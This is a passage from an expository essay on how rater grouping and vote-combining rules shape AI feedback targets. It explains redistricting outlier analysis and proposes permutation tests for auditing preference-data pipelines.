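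Ghafouri and colleagues did not compare these counts with those a random half of the raters would produce. A rough calculation suggests that chance could account for many of the 11 flips and some of the 17. If the share of raters who consider a prompt harmful is spread evenly between 20% and 80% across the 150 prompts, choosing half of the 100 raters at random would move a share near 50% by about 4 points on average, enough to flip about ten prompts. If the shares are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, about six would flip. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 13-point gap in average scores, which is more than five times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference).

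It is also unclear whether the filter selects better raters. The PluriHarms prompts range from harmless to dangerous, often within one theme. A rater who rates every question about self-harm as dangerous will look consistent, while one who distinguishes requests for safety advice from requests for instructions may not. The researchers do find inconsistent ratings that are hard to defend, such as a rater who gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a nearly identical one. They leave open whether filtering by consistency would improve a reward model.

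The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. A developer could therefore filter raters by consistency to make the target stricter without noticeably changing the pool's demographic makeup, and an auditor who checked only demographics would probably miss it.

### The same raters under a different rule

Ali and colleagues also kept the raters and changed how they handled disagreement. On average, about three people had rated each response, and they disagreed in 85% of cases. The researchers trained models on five versions of the toxicity ratings and compared each with the original, untrained model:

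| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Take the first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

In this experiment, the rule for combining ratings affected toxicity more than the gender of the raters did. Keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote lowered toxicity by a further 0.084, more than twice the 0.035 difference between training on women's and men's feedback.

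Part of the effect may come from the amount of data. Keeping every rating gives 5,475 toxicity ratings, while keeping only unanimous ones leaves roughly 250 responses. But averaging did better than taking the first rating by 0.083, even though both leave one label per response. The reduction in toxicity also depended on the rating scale, falling from 0.242 to 0.198 when the researchers converted the five-point scale to two options and dropped neutral ratings.

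A rule that picks one winner can also change which response seems most popular. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), Chua, Lee and colleagues asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge AI responses to 107 prompts on local issues. Three people judged each prompt, and each could accept any number of the three responses, labeled A, B and C. When the researchers kept only the most accepted response to each prompt, A won 57 times, B 36 and C 14. But when they counted every response that at least two of the three people accepted, A qualified 79 times, B 80 and C 73. Two or more responses tied for first on 44 prompts, so a tie-breaking rule that favored A could by itself have produced A's lead of 21 prompts over B.

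These experiments change the combining rule but don't move raters between groups. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) changed the grouping in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*. They programmed 60 simulated raters in three groups of 20, which preferred concise, detailed and technical answers respectively. The raters followed their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time and together produced 971 comparisons on 20 prompts.

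A single reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons agreed with 46.9% of the judgments of raters it had not been trained on. Agreement was 56.2% for one group and about 41% for each of the others. When the researchers sorted the comparisons into three clusters and fitted a reward model to each, overall agreement rose to 67.9%, and the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

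Gopinadh and colleagues conclude that pooling lets a majority outweigh minorities, but their three groups were the same size. Pooling also does not explain why the pooled model did worse than a coin toss. For any two answers, at least two of the three groups prefer the same one, so a score that always matched that preference would agree with about 60% of judgments. The pooled model may have had too little data, since it fit 768 weights to only about 730 comparisons.

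A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible and lets researchers check their results against preferences they wrote themselves, but it cannot show how many distinct groups exist among real raters, how sharply they differ, or how much a commercial model would change. The researchers also trained reward models but did not use them to train a language model. They ended up with three targets, which a developer who wants a single model would still have to merge.

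### Noise, group differences and different questions

A new set of raters may produce a different ranking for three common reasons. The first is sampling noise, since two random samples from the same population will differ by chance. The second is that the groups may have different preferences, and the third is that they may have similar preferences but ask about different things.

An older dataset contains examples of all three. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records conversations that 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, had with 21 language models in late 2023. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer. Those models are now obsolete, so the rankings matter less than what changed them.

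Noise was large in small samples. When Kirk and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of 100 people, support was spread fairly evenly among the top ten models. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) reports that rankings of speech systems for Indian languages became stable with about 100 raters for seven systems and about 200 for five. The test for stability, a rank correlation of at least 0.95, was stricter for the shorter list, which helps explain why it needed more raters. Swapping two neighbors lowers the correlation to 0.96 in a list of seven and to 0.90 in a list of five.

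Noise also depends on how a developer divides the work among raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) used real ratings to simulate comparisons between two models, one of which had 30% of its responses randomly altered. In one dataset, the same raters had labeled batches of 20 social media comments. Telling the models apart by accuracy took 500 ratings when the simulation ignored the batches and 2,500 when it accounted for them. A rater's habits affect all their ratings in a batch, so 20 ratings from one person are less informative than 20 from different people.

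Rankings in PRISM also differed by region. Compared with their overall positions, Mistral 7B rose seven places among participants from Africa, Llama 7B fell seven among those from Asia, and PaLM 2 fell four among those from the United States. Chance probably exaggerated these differences, because each region supplied only part of the sample and these were the largest movements among 21 models and several regions.

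Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) also found differences between groups in a much larger study, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, which collected comparisons of 28 models from 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers work for Prolific, a company that recruits study participants. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, for example, ranked second among British participants aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 or over. The averages include some noise because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate statistically.

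In both studies, people chose their own topics, so a difference in rank between groups may reflect the questions they asked. In PRISM, Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not when participants could talk about anything, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. People in the United States asked about abortion more often than people elsewhere, and older participants asked more about elections and travel than younger ones. A group that talks more about controversial subjects could rank Zephyr higher even if its members judge each answer the same way as everyone else.

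Different questions are only part of the explanation. Kirk and colleagues found nearly identical prompts from people with different backgrounds, including "Does God exist?" from seven religious and seven nonreligious participants, and people still differed in which answers they preferred. Giving everyone the same prompts, as Li and colleagues did, removes the effect of topic more reliably, but the result then depends on which prompts the researcher picks. The result also depends on how much weight each group gets. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that small changes in these weights can alter which models one voting method selects.

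### Who gets to choose the model

Kirk and colleagues also measured how well a model chosen by one set of people suited a wider population. Separately for the United States and Britain, they repeatedly drew a sample of participants and found the model that the sample rated highest on average. Some samples were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a group matched to the national census. Others contained 100 people who were all men, all White or all at least 45 years old.

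Smaller samples were more likely to choose a model that suited the population less well. Samples from a single group also tended to choose models that suited people outside that group less well, which a population average could hide. In the United States, for example, samples of 100 White participants tended to choose models that suited the whole population better than those chosen by representative samples, but left non-White participants worse off. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice among the four or fewer models on offer.

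This design resembles a neutral ensemble, the set of random alternatives that outlier analysis compares with the actual choice. But Kirk and colleagues had no real developer's pool to test, and they varied who was in the sample rather than how its members were grouped.

One sample could be swapped for another because the average participant had rated 14 of the 21 models. NVIDIA's collection has three to five raters per pair, so it allows far fewer such swaps.

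## How outlier analysis detects a manipulated electoral map

Researchers who study redistricting have an actual choice to test, the map that a legislature enacted, and software that can generate alternatives. Kirk and colleagues had no such choice to test. According to *Spanning Tree Methods for Sampling Graph Partitions* (Cannon, Duchin and colleagues, 2022), expert witnesses since about 2013 have sampled plausible maps without using partisan data and treated the results as the normal range. Such a sample is the neutral ensemble for outlier analysis.

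The researcher writes the legal rules as constraints, samples many maps that satisfy them, computes the same test statistic for every map from the same votes, and finds where the enacted map falls in the distribution. Suppose a party wins 13 seats under the enacted map, but wins between 8 and 10 in almost all of 10,000 sampled maps and 13 in only two. The rules and the location of the voters are then a poor explanation for its 13 seats.

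### From legal rules to constraints

Researchers represent a state as a network. Each point is a precinct, the smallest area for which officials report votes, and a line joins any two precincts that share a border. An electoral map assigns each point to a district. Most states have between 5,000 and 10,000 precincts (DeFord, Duchin and Solomon, 2019, *Recombination*).

Some rules are easy to translate. Each district must be connected, and its population must be close to the average, for example within 1%. Other rules require judgment. Most states call for compact districts, meaning ones with a regular shape, but very few define "compact". One common measure, the Polsby–Popper score, is 4π times a district's area divided by the square of its perimeter. It is 1 for a circle and close to 0 for a long, thin shape. Another measure counts the pairs of neighboring precincts that lie in different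 districts. The researcher also has to decide how to count split counties and how to represent the Voting Rights Act, the 1965 federal law that protects minority voters. Neutrality between parties is the simplest rule to follow, because the researcher can leave party data out of the sampling program.

DeFord and colleagues point out that the legal texts always allow more than one mathematical reading. A strict reading still leaves far too many maps to list. Minnesota, for example, requires each State Senate district to consist of two State House districts. Even with the House districts fixed, there are more than 6 × 10¹⁸ ways to pair them.

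The researcher must also choose which votes to use. Results from district races are often unsuitable because a party may not have run a candidate in every district, so researchers usually take a statewide race and add up its votes by district under each map.

McWhorter and DeFord (2025), in *Free Elections in the Free State*, show how much the choice of election data can matter. They used eight past elections to compare New Hampshire's enacted maps for its State Senate and five-member Executive Council with millions of sampled maps. New Hampshire voters often split their tickets. In 2020, the Republican candidate for governor won by more than 30 points, while Joe Biden carried the state by 7. In close elections, both enacted maps favored Republicans more than the sampled maps typically did. In landslides, they gave Republicans no such advantage and sometimes favored Democrats. An analyst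 who used only the 2020 governor's race could have missed the Republican advantage in close elections.

The sample also helped locate the cause. One Executive Council district combines the Democratic-leaning towns of Hanover, Keene and Concord, and its Republican vote share is well below that of the districts containing those towns in most sampled maps. The districts containing Dover and Portsmouth have higher Republican shares than usual. One would expect this pattern from packing.

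### Why the baseline is not proportionality

A party's share of seats can be far below its share of votes even when the map is fair, as Massachusetts shows. Republicans there often win 30% to 40% of the vote in statewide races, but as of 2018 they had not won a seat in the US House of Representatives since 1994. In *Locating the Representational Baseline*, Duchin, Gladkova and colleagues (2018) tested whether any map could have given them a seat, using votes from 13 presidential and US Senate elections and assuming nine districts throughout.

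They first ignored the shape of districts and even whether they were contiguous. They ranked towns by the Republican margin per resident and added them to a collection from the top down, for as long as the collection had a Republican majority. If the largest such collection had fewer people than one district, no map built from whole towns could contain a Republican district. This happened in five of the 13 elections. In the 2008 Senate race, for example, the Republican candidate won 32% of the vote, which would translate to almost three seats under proportional representation. But nobody could have assembled even one Republican district from whole towns or whole precincts, however scattered.

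The result depends on how evenly a party's voters are spread. George W. Bush won 35.2% of the Massachusetts vote in 2000, and Donald Trump won 35.3% in 2016. Bush's votes could not have produced a single Republican district made of whole towns, but Trump's could have produced two, if shape did not matter, because his support varied more from town to town. The baseline therefore differs between elections as well as between states. However, the 2021 study *Asymmetry in Political Geography and Compactness in Districting* reports simulations in which Massachusetts Republicans win 1.8 seats on average, a result that the votes from the 2008 Senate race could not have produced.

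Formulas that allow for some disproportion have the same problem. The efficiency gap, which compares the parties' wasted votes, is roughly 2V − S − ½, where V is a party's share of the vote and S is its share of the seats. A party with 32% of the vote and no seats therefore has a gap of 14%. Analysts often treat a gap of more than 8% as a sign of gerrymandering. In five of the Massachusetts elections, every possible map had a gap of at least 11%, so the 8% threshold would have flagged even a map drawn to minimize the gap. An ensemble avoids this error because the sampled maps are drawn on the same geography as the enacted one.

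### How researchers sample maps

Most samplers start with one valid map and change it at random, step by step. This process is a Markov chain if the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current map. Under suitable conditions, including that the chain can reach every valid map, the probability of being at each map approaches a fixed value. These values form the chain's stationary distribution. A chain has mixed when it has run long enough that its starting map has almost no effect on which map it is at now. Researchers can rarely prove how many steps this takes.

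The simplest sampler is Flip. It picks a precinct on the border between two districts and moves it to the neighboring district if the new map still satisfies the constraints. Adjusting the chain to keep its current map at some steps gives every valid map the same long-run probability. Each step is fast and easy to explain in court, but it changes very little of the map. *Compactness Statistics for Spanning Tree Recombination* (Clelland, Bossenbroek and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier comparison in which Flip chains with different starting maps still gave different results after 10 million steps. Equal probability also has a drawback, because most maps that meet the basic rules have long, winding districts unlike those that people draw.

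DeFord and colleagues developed ReCom, short for recombination, to address both problems. At each step, ReCom merges two neighboring districts and draws a random spanning tree, a set of lines that connects all the precincts in the merged area without forming any loops. Removing any one line splits the tree into two connected pieces. ReCom looks for a line whose removal gives two pieces of nearly equal population, and these become the new districts. If there is no such line, it draws another tree. In the comparison that Clelland and colleagues describe, ReCom chains with different starting maps gave similar results after 20,000 steps.

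ReCom favors compact districts because they contain more spanning trees. Suppose a state has eight equal precincts in two rows of four and needs two districts. There are four ways to divide it into connected districts of four precincts. One gives two squares, one gives two straight strips, and two give L-shapes. With two districts, the probability of each map is proportional to the number of spanning trees in one district, times the number in the other, times the number of pairs of neighboring precincts that the border separates. A square has four spanning trees, while a strip or an L-shape has one. The map with two squares has a weight of 4 × 4 × 2 = 32, and each of the others has a weight of 1 × 1 × 4 = 4. ReCom draws the squares 73% of the time, compared with 25% if all four maps were equally likely.

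For three or more districts, nobody has found a formula for ReCom's stationary distribution, which makes it harder to say exactly what the enacted map is being compared with. Cannon and colleagues therefore created a reversible version, which rejects some proposed changes. A chain is reversible if, in the long run, it moves from any map P to any map Q as often as from Q to P. In their version, a map's probability is proportional to the product of its districts' spanning-tree counts. The map with two squares would have a probability of 16/19, or 84%. Cannon and colleagues report that the method produces good samples for full-sized problems within an hour. *Metropolized Forest Recombination for Monte Carlo Sampling of Graph Partitions* (2019) describes another reversible version, which tracks a spanning tree for each district and lets the researcher choose other target distributions.

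Sequential Monte Carlo builds maps from scratch instead of altering an existing one. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Sampling Balanced and Compact Redistricting Plans* (McCartan and Imai, 2020) introduced an algorithm that starts with many blank copies of the state and carves one district out of each by cutting a random spanning tree. It then weights each partial map to correct for how often the procedure produces maps of that kind. If it produces one kind twice as often as it should, each map of that kind counts half as much. The algorithm uses these weights to choose which partial maps to continue, then carves out the next district.

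When a map has many districts, repeated selection can leave a final sample in which most maps descend from a few early ones and therefore look alike. *Generalized Sequential Monte Carlo Sampling for Redistricting Simulation* (O'Sullivan, Imai and McCartan, 2026) reduces this problem by adding steps that merge and redivide neighboring regions, much as ReCom does. Its algorithm can also split off a region large enough for several districts, and it can handle districts that elect different numbers of representatives. The paper applies it to the lower house of the Irish parliament, which has 174 seats in 43 districts, and to the 203 districts of the Pennsylvania House of Representatives, neither of which the original algorithm could handle.

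All these methods require the researcher to make choices that party neutrality does not determine. In sequential Monte Carlo, for example, a number called ρ controls how strongly the sample favors compact districts. O'Sullivan and colleagues note that the usual value of 1 is convenient for computation but has no moral or legal significance. Researchers can at least check whether a sample depends on the map from which the chain started. For New Hampshire's State Senate, McWhorter and DeFord ran ReCom for 10 million steps from each of 11 starting maps, including the enacted one, and compared the resulting distributions.

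### Testing a map when the chain has not mixed

A chain can pass such checks even when it has missed a large part of the possible maps. *Assessing significance in a Markov chain without mixing* (Chikina, Frieze and Pegden, 2016) presents a test that remains valid even then. The test starts at the enacted map, takes a fixed number of random steps, and computes the test statistic for every map along the way. The enacted map is an ε-outlier if its value is among the most extreme fraction ε of all the values on this walk, including its own.

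The null hypothesis is that the enacted map is a random draw from the chain's stationary distribution. If this is true and the chain is reversible, the probability that the map is an ε-outlier is at most √(2ε). For example, if the enacted map is among the most extreme one in a million, ε is 0.000001 and the bound is 0.0014, or about 1 in 700. A map must be among the most extreme 1 in 800 to be significant at the 5% level, and among the most extreme 1 in 20,000 to be significant at the 1% level.

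The proof is short, especially for the case where the starting map has the single most extreme value. Let p be the probability of this on a walk through k + 1 maps that begins with a random draw from the stationary distribution. From any map along such a walk, the later steps form a random walk, and because the chain is reversible, so do the earlier steps read backwards. If the map is the most extreme on both sides, it is the most extreme on the whole walk. The probability of this is at least p² for each of the k + 1 positions. Only one map can have the single most extreme value, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. Therefore (k + 1)p² ≤ 1, and p is at most 1/√(k + 1), which is 1 in 1,000 for a walk through a million maps.

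With a million independent maps, the probability would be one in a million. The bound is much weaker because successive maps on a walk resemble each other, so a typical map can look extreme for a long time. Chikina and colleagues illustrate this with a walker who moves left or right at random around a very large ring of numbered places. After a million steps, the chance that the starting place is still the lowest number visited is about 1 in 2,500. No general test of this kind can therefore do much better than a square-root bound.

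The test works best with a statistic that responds to small changes in the map. The number of seats a party wins is a poor choice because many precincts may have to move before a seat changes hands. Chikina and colleagues used the variance of the Democratic vote share across districts and the difference between the median and mean share. They chose familiar measures partly to show that they hadn't picked whichever statistics worked after trying many, which would have required a statistical correction.

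Pennsylvania's congressional map was tested with walks of 2⁴⁰ steps, about 1.1 trillion, under four definitions of compactness. All eight results had p-values below 0.0004, which showed that the enacted map would be a very unusual random draw. The walks could not show how many seats each party would win under a typical map, because several districts were still roughly where they had started even after so many steps.

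*Separating Effect from Significance in Markov Chain Tests* (Chikina, Frieze and colleagues, 2019) avoids the square root with a method that Julian Besag and Peter Clifford published in 1989. The researcher walks from the enacted map to another map, then starts many new walks of the same length from there. Under the null hypothesis, the enacted map and the endpoints of the new walks are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change any probabilities. With 999 new walks, the chance that the enacted map is the most extreme of the 1,000 maps is therefore at most 1 in 1,000. The √(2ε) test gives a bound of 4.5% for a map that is the most extreme of 1,000 on a single walk.

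Repeating the √(2ε) test on the same map adds little evidence against the null hypothesis, because a randomly drawn map could happen to be unusual, and an unusual map may look extreme on every walk. The mathematician Jonathan Mattingly joined the original three researchers for the 2019 paper, which solves this problem with a test of a claim about the map itself. Every valid map has some probability of being an ε-outlier on a walk of a given length. The enacted map is an (ε, α)-outlier if its probability is in the top fraction α of all valid maps, weighted by the stationary distribution.

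Because this is a fixed property of the map, further walks do provide more evidence. If the map is not an (ε, α)-outlier, the probability that it is an ε-outlier on every one of m independent walks is at most

(2ε/α)^(m/2)

If ε is one in a million and α is one in a thousand, the bound is 4.5% for one walk, 0.2% for two and 0.0004% for four. In this test, ε and α describe how unusual the map is, and the number of walks determines how confident the researcher can be. None of these values guarantees that the test will catch a biased map. Clark and colleagues studied that question separately.

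### The Wisconsin Assembly map

In *An analysis of the Act 43 Wisconsin Assembly district map* (2018), Chikina, Frieze and Pegden applied the √(2ε) test to the map for the lower house of Wisconsin's legislature. To test whether the map's Republican advantage resulted from where the state's voters live, they divided Wisconsin into 7,292 small areas and took random walks of roughly a trillion steps from the enacted map. At each step, they moved one area to a neighboring district and calculated the efficiency gap from the 2012 presidential vote.

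Every map on a walk had to have connected districts of nearly equal population and stay within a limit on irregular shapes. Three of the four walks also kept intact every county that the enacted map did not split, and left the seven districts with a majority of minority voters unchanged. These extra constraints addressed the possible defense that the map favored Republicans only because its drafters respected county lines and protected minority voters.

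| Limit on irregular shapes | Counties and minority districts protected | Maps with at least as large a gap (ε) | Upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total perimeter | Yes | 2.7 per 100 million | 0.0002 |
| Sum of inverse compactness scores | Yes | 1.6 per 100 million | 0.0002 |
| Sum of squared inverse scores | Yes | 1.0 per 100 million | 0.0001 |
| Sum of inverse compactness scores | No | 35 per 100 million | 0.0008 |

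A random valid map would therefore have had a less than 1 in 1,000 chance of standing out as much as the enacted one, whichever constraints the researchers used. Small random changes almost always made the map less favorable to Republicans, which would be surprising if the advantage came from geography alone. But all four walks used votes from one election, and the New Hampshire case shows that the choice of election can affect the result. Like the Pennsylvania test, this one doesn't estimate how many seats Republicans would have won under a typical map.

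### Outlier evidence in court

Pennsylvania's congressional map was an early court test of these methods. In 2012, Republican candidates won 13 of the state's 18 seats with just under 49% of the vote. The League of Women Voters sued in 2017 and called two expert witnesses who compared the map with random ones. According to McCartan and Imai, Jowei Chen generated two sets of 500 maps from scratch. In the second set, he also limited how many incumbents had to run against each other. Wesley Pegden ran a reversible Markov chain for a trillion steps and used the √(2ε) test. Both concluded that the map was an extreme outlier.

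Wendy Tam Cho, the expert for the other side, objected that Chen's maps did not come from a specified distribution, so they might differ systematically from the full set of valid maps. This was a weakness that later samplers were designed to correct. She also objected, correctly, that Pegden's chain had explored only maps close to the enacted one, but his p-values were valid even if the chain had not mixed. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court struck down the map in January 2018 and drew a replacement the next month.

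The US Supreme Court, however, ruled five to four in *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019) that federal courts cannot decide claims of partisan gerrymandering. According to DeFord and colleagues, the majority saw no workable way for federal judges to decide how extreme an outlier must be to break the law. Better sampling would not meet this objection, because even if an ensemble shows that a map is more extreme than 99.9% of the alternatives, someone still has to decide where the legal limit lies. Justice Elena Kagan argued in her dissent that ensembles would help courts make that decision.

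State courts continued to hear such claims under their own constitutions. Later in 2019, a North Carolina court unanimously struck down the state's legislative maps. Clelland and colleagues say Mattingly's ensemble analysis played a key role in that case. Cannon and colleagues counted at least 11 cases with ensemble evidence between the 2020 census and 2022. In September 2026, O'Sullivan and colleagues wrote that simulation methods had gained broad acceptance among scholars and courts, citing a 2024 Utah case among others. Not every challenge has used them, however, and the plaintiffs who challenged New Hampshire's maps did not use an ensemble.

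In April 2026, the US Supreme Court changed the rules for a different kind of claim, that a map weakens the votes of a racial minority. The case, *Louisiana v. Callais*, concerned Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act. NPR's *Supreme Court calls Louisiana's House map an 'unconstitutional racial gerrymander'* (2026) reports that the court ruled six to three against a Louisiana map with a second majority-Black district. Under the new test, challengers who propose alternative maps must show that their maps meet all of the state's legitimate goals, including partisan ones, according to JURIST's *Divided Supreme Court affirms Louisiana gerrymander ruling* (2026).

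*Supreme Court Decides Louisiana v. Callais*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, explains that minority voters are entitled to whatever opportunity results from the "permissible criteria the state sets as the algorithmic parameters". This resembles the reasoning behind a neutral ensemble, since the baseline is what the rules produce rather than a proportional share. Unlike the rules for a neutral ensemble, however, the state's rules may now include party advantage. *The Supreme Court's Striking Regression on Partisan Gerrymandering*, an opinion article by Potter and Smith (2026), criticizes the court for treating partisan gerrymandering as a legitimate purpose.

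As of late 2026, outlier evidence of partisan bias is useful mainly in state courts. In federal cases about race, a challenger who samples maps without regard to party may be making the wrong comparison. If the sampled maps must also serve the state's partisan goals, a map drawn for party advantage may look ordinary among them.

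## Building a neutral ensemble for a feedback pipeline

To run an outlier analysis on a feedback pipeline, an auditor would replace votes with recorded judgments and districts with groups of raters. Most of the parts are established, since statisticians have compared actual assignments with random ones since the 1930s. The combination is still a proposal. It has five steps:

1. Freeze the judgments. The auditor fixes one version of the records and changes nothing in it afterwards. This is established practice. For example, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) names the exact revision of NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data that it audits.
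2. Write down the rules the grouping had to obey, such as group sizes, languages, workload and prompt coverage. Redistricting researchers do this routinely. For raters it is a proposal.
3. Sample many groupings at random under those rules. This is established, and researchers have already shuffled raters for other purposes, for instance in *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026).
4. Recompute the aggregated target under each sampled grouping and under the actual one, using the same procedure every time. This step is a proposal, and it can be expensive.
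5. Compute one test statistic for every grouping and find where the actual grouping ranks. The ranking is established, but the choice of statistic for a feedback pipeline is not.

The second step needs records that developers rarely publish. For NVIDIA's data, the rules would have to include the number of raters per pair, the qualifications required for each kind of task, and how many examples each person rated. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), 189 raters produced the MultiPref dataset, averaging 225 examples each, while roughly 1,000 raters produced HelpSteer2, averaging about 75. The auditor has to move all of a rater's judgments together, so reassigning one MultiPref rater moves about 225 judgments.

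### The null hypothesis

The auditor tests the hypothesis that the developer drew the grouping without regard to the raters' preferences. To calculate a probability, the auditor needs the stricter hypothesis that, given the frozen judgments, the developer was equally likely to choose any grouping the rules permit.

If larger values of the statistic are more extreme, the p-value is the share of permitted groupings whose statistic is at least as large as the actual grouping's. At most 5% of the permitted groupings can have a p-value of 5% or less, so a grouping drawn at random has at most a 5% chance of being one of them. *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2020) proves this for any set of permitted arrangements.

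The paper's title refers to an experiment by the statistician Ronald Fisher. He gave a woman eight cups of tea in random order, four with the milk poured first, and asked her to pick out those four. There are 70 possible orders, so if she could not taste the difference, she had a 1 in 70 chance of getting them all right. This would be true even if she had a favorite order, because the experimenter randomized the cups. Similarly, the raters can have any preferences, and they don't have to be a random sample of the public.

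However, developers might not group raters at random. A company might sort them by vendor or sign-up date. The auditor then has to assume that raters whom the rules treat alike are exchangeable. This is plausible for people from one country who signed up in different weeks, but much less so for people from different countries. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* similarly assumes that records are exchangeable within each domain, so it shuffles them only within domains.

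If a developer clusters raters by their inferred preferences, as some proposals for protecting minorities do, the hypothesis is false by design, and the auditor learns nothing new by rejecting it.

### Sampling by shuffling

The main difference from maps is that a group of raters does not have to be connected. DeFord and colleagues point out that drawing connected maps with equal probability runs into known computational limits, which is one reason their field relies on long random walks. The auditor can instead put the raters in a random order and cut the list into groups of the required sizes. Every such grouping is equally likely and each draw is independent, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether a random walk has mixed.

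If b of N random groupings are at least as extreme as the actual one, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + N)

The extra 1 counts the actual grouping. If the null hypothesis is true, the actual grouping and the N random ones are exchangeable, so each is equally likely to rank highest. With 999 random groupings, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses the same formula to compare two AI systems by their human scores.

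Many analysts use the more natural-looking b/N instead, but it flags too many innocent cases. Phipson and Smyth (2010) calculate in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that with 20 random draws and a 5% threshold, b/N gives a false alarm 9.5% of the time. The error shrinks as N grows, but it remains serious for an auditor who runs many tests. Suppose an auditor tested each of NVIDIA's 40,476 pairs separately, with 1,000 random groupings per pair and a statistic that never ties. By chance alone, b/N would be exactly zero for about 40 pairs, and no correction for multiple testing would remove them.

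The formula assumes that the auditor counts ties as at least as extreme, which can only make the test more cautious. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting*, describe breaking ties at random instead. According to Phipson and Smyth, drawing the same grouping twice also makes the formula slightly too cautious, but the effect is noticeable only when few groupings are possible.

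When there are few possible groupings, the auditor can list them all, but there may be too few for the test to give a conclusive result. For example, if a developer must keep six vendors whole and combine them into two groups of three, there are only ten possible groupings, so the p-value cannot fall below 10%, whichever one the developer chose.

### Counting the 25-rater example

In the earlier example of 25 raters in five groups of five, a response with nine supporters wins the vote of groups if three groups contain three supporters each. A random shuffle is equally likely to put the nine supporters in any nine of the 25 places, and there are 2,042,975 ways to choose nine places. To count the winning arrangements, choose three of the five groups (10 ways), then three of the five places in each (10 ways per group):

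10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000

The response therefore wins in 0.49% of random groupings. If a developer's grouping makes it win, the p-value is 0.0049, which is strong evidence against a neutral draw. An auditor who sampled 999 groupings instead of counting them all would find about five wins and get a p-value near 0.006.

The same outcome becomes much weaker evidence as support grows:

| Supporters among 25 raters | Possible arrangements | Arrangements that win | Share |
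|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2,042,975 | 10,000 | 0.49% |
| 10 | 3,268,760 | 115,000 | 3.5% |
| 11 | 4,457,400 | 610,500 | 13.7% |
| 12 | 5,200,300 | 1,834,250 | 35.3% |

With 12 supporters, a minority still beats a majority of 13, but about 35% of random groupings produce that result, so it isn't evidence of manipulation. The test would not detect a developer who had arranged it deliberately. Manipulation would be easier to detect if the developer had arranged for the 12 supporters to win four groups instead of the three they needed. The auditor could then use the number of groups won as the statistic, and the p-value would be just under 1%.

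The count also depends on the rules for grouping raters. Suppose 15 of the raters work in English and 10 in French, all nine supporters work in English, and the developer has to keep the languages in separate groups. The auditor may then shuffle raters only within each language. There are 5,005 ways to arrange the nine supporters among the 15 English places, and they win in 1,000 of them. The p-value rises from 0.49% to 20%, although the judgments and the grouping are the same. An auditor who overlooked the language rule would blame the developer for a result that the rule largely explains.

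### Rules that break the symmetry

A language rule is easy to handle because doing two permitted rearrangements in turn, or undoing one, still keeps every rater within their language. When a rule has this property, the formula holds whether the auditor assumes a random draw or exchangeable raters. Caps on a group's total workload and requirements about prompt coverage usually lack this property.

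If the developer drew the grouping at random from the permitted ones, rules about which groupings are allowed cause only practical difficulty. Hemerik and Goeman's theorem covers any permitted set, so the auditor can shuffle freely, discard every grouping that breaks a rule, and apply the formula to the rest.

Imposing requirements on random groupings can leave very few of them. Suppose a developer divides a large pool of people into five equal groups, and every group must contain at least one of the ten people who judged a given prompt. A random grouping meets this requirement 52% of the time. If the developer imposes it for 20 prompts, each judged by ten different people, only about one random grouping in 400,000 meets it for all of them.

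The auditor can then use a random walk instead, as redistricting researchers do. The walk starts from the actual grouping. Each step picks two raters at random and swaps their groups if the result still obeys the rules, and otherwise leaves the grouping unchanged. This chain is reversible and gives every permitted grouping the same long-run probability, so the tests developed for district maps apply without proof that the chain has mixed.

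Besag and Clifford's method, which runs separate walks from a shared midpoint, keeps the simpler formula (1 + b)/(1 + N). The test is valid for walks of any length, but if they are too short, the comparison groupings will closely resemble the actual one and the test will rarely detect manipulation.

The formula can fail when the auditor has no random draw and assumes that the raters are exchangeable. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (Ramdas, Barber and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example with four independent random scores, where the statistic is the sum of the first two. The analyst compares the actual order with two others. One swaps the first score with the third and the second with the fourth, and the other swaps the first with the fourth and the second with the third. Both alternatives put the same two scores in front, so the actual order has a larger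 sum than both half the time. A valid p-value would be 1/3 or lower at most a third of the time, but this one is 1/3 half the time. The set of permitted swaps is not closed, because doing both in turn gives a third rearrangement that is not on the list.

An auditor could easily make this mistake by requiring the random groupings to differ substantially from the actual one, for example by moving exactly half of each group. Ramdas and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a similar requirement in medical and genetic comparisons can produce far too many false alarms at strict thresholds.

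They also provide a repair, in which the analyst draws one extra rearrangement from the permitted set, applies it in reverse to the actual data, and then applies the other N random rearrangements to the result. In the example with four scores, this gives a p-value of 1/3 only a sixth of the time. But the p-value depends on the extra draw, so two auditors with the same data may get different ones. They can average the p-values over many such draws, but they then have to double the average to be sure it is valid.

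### Annotation pools and evaluation slices

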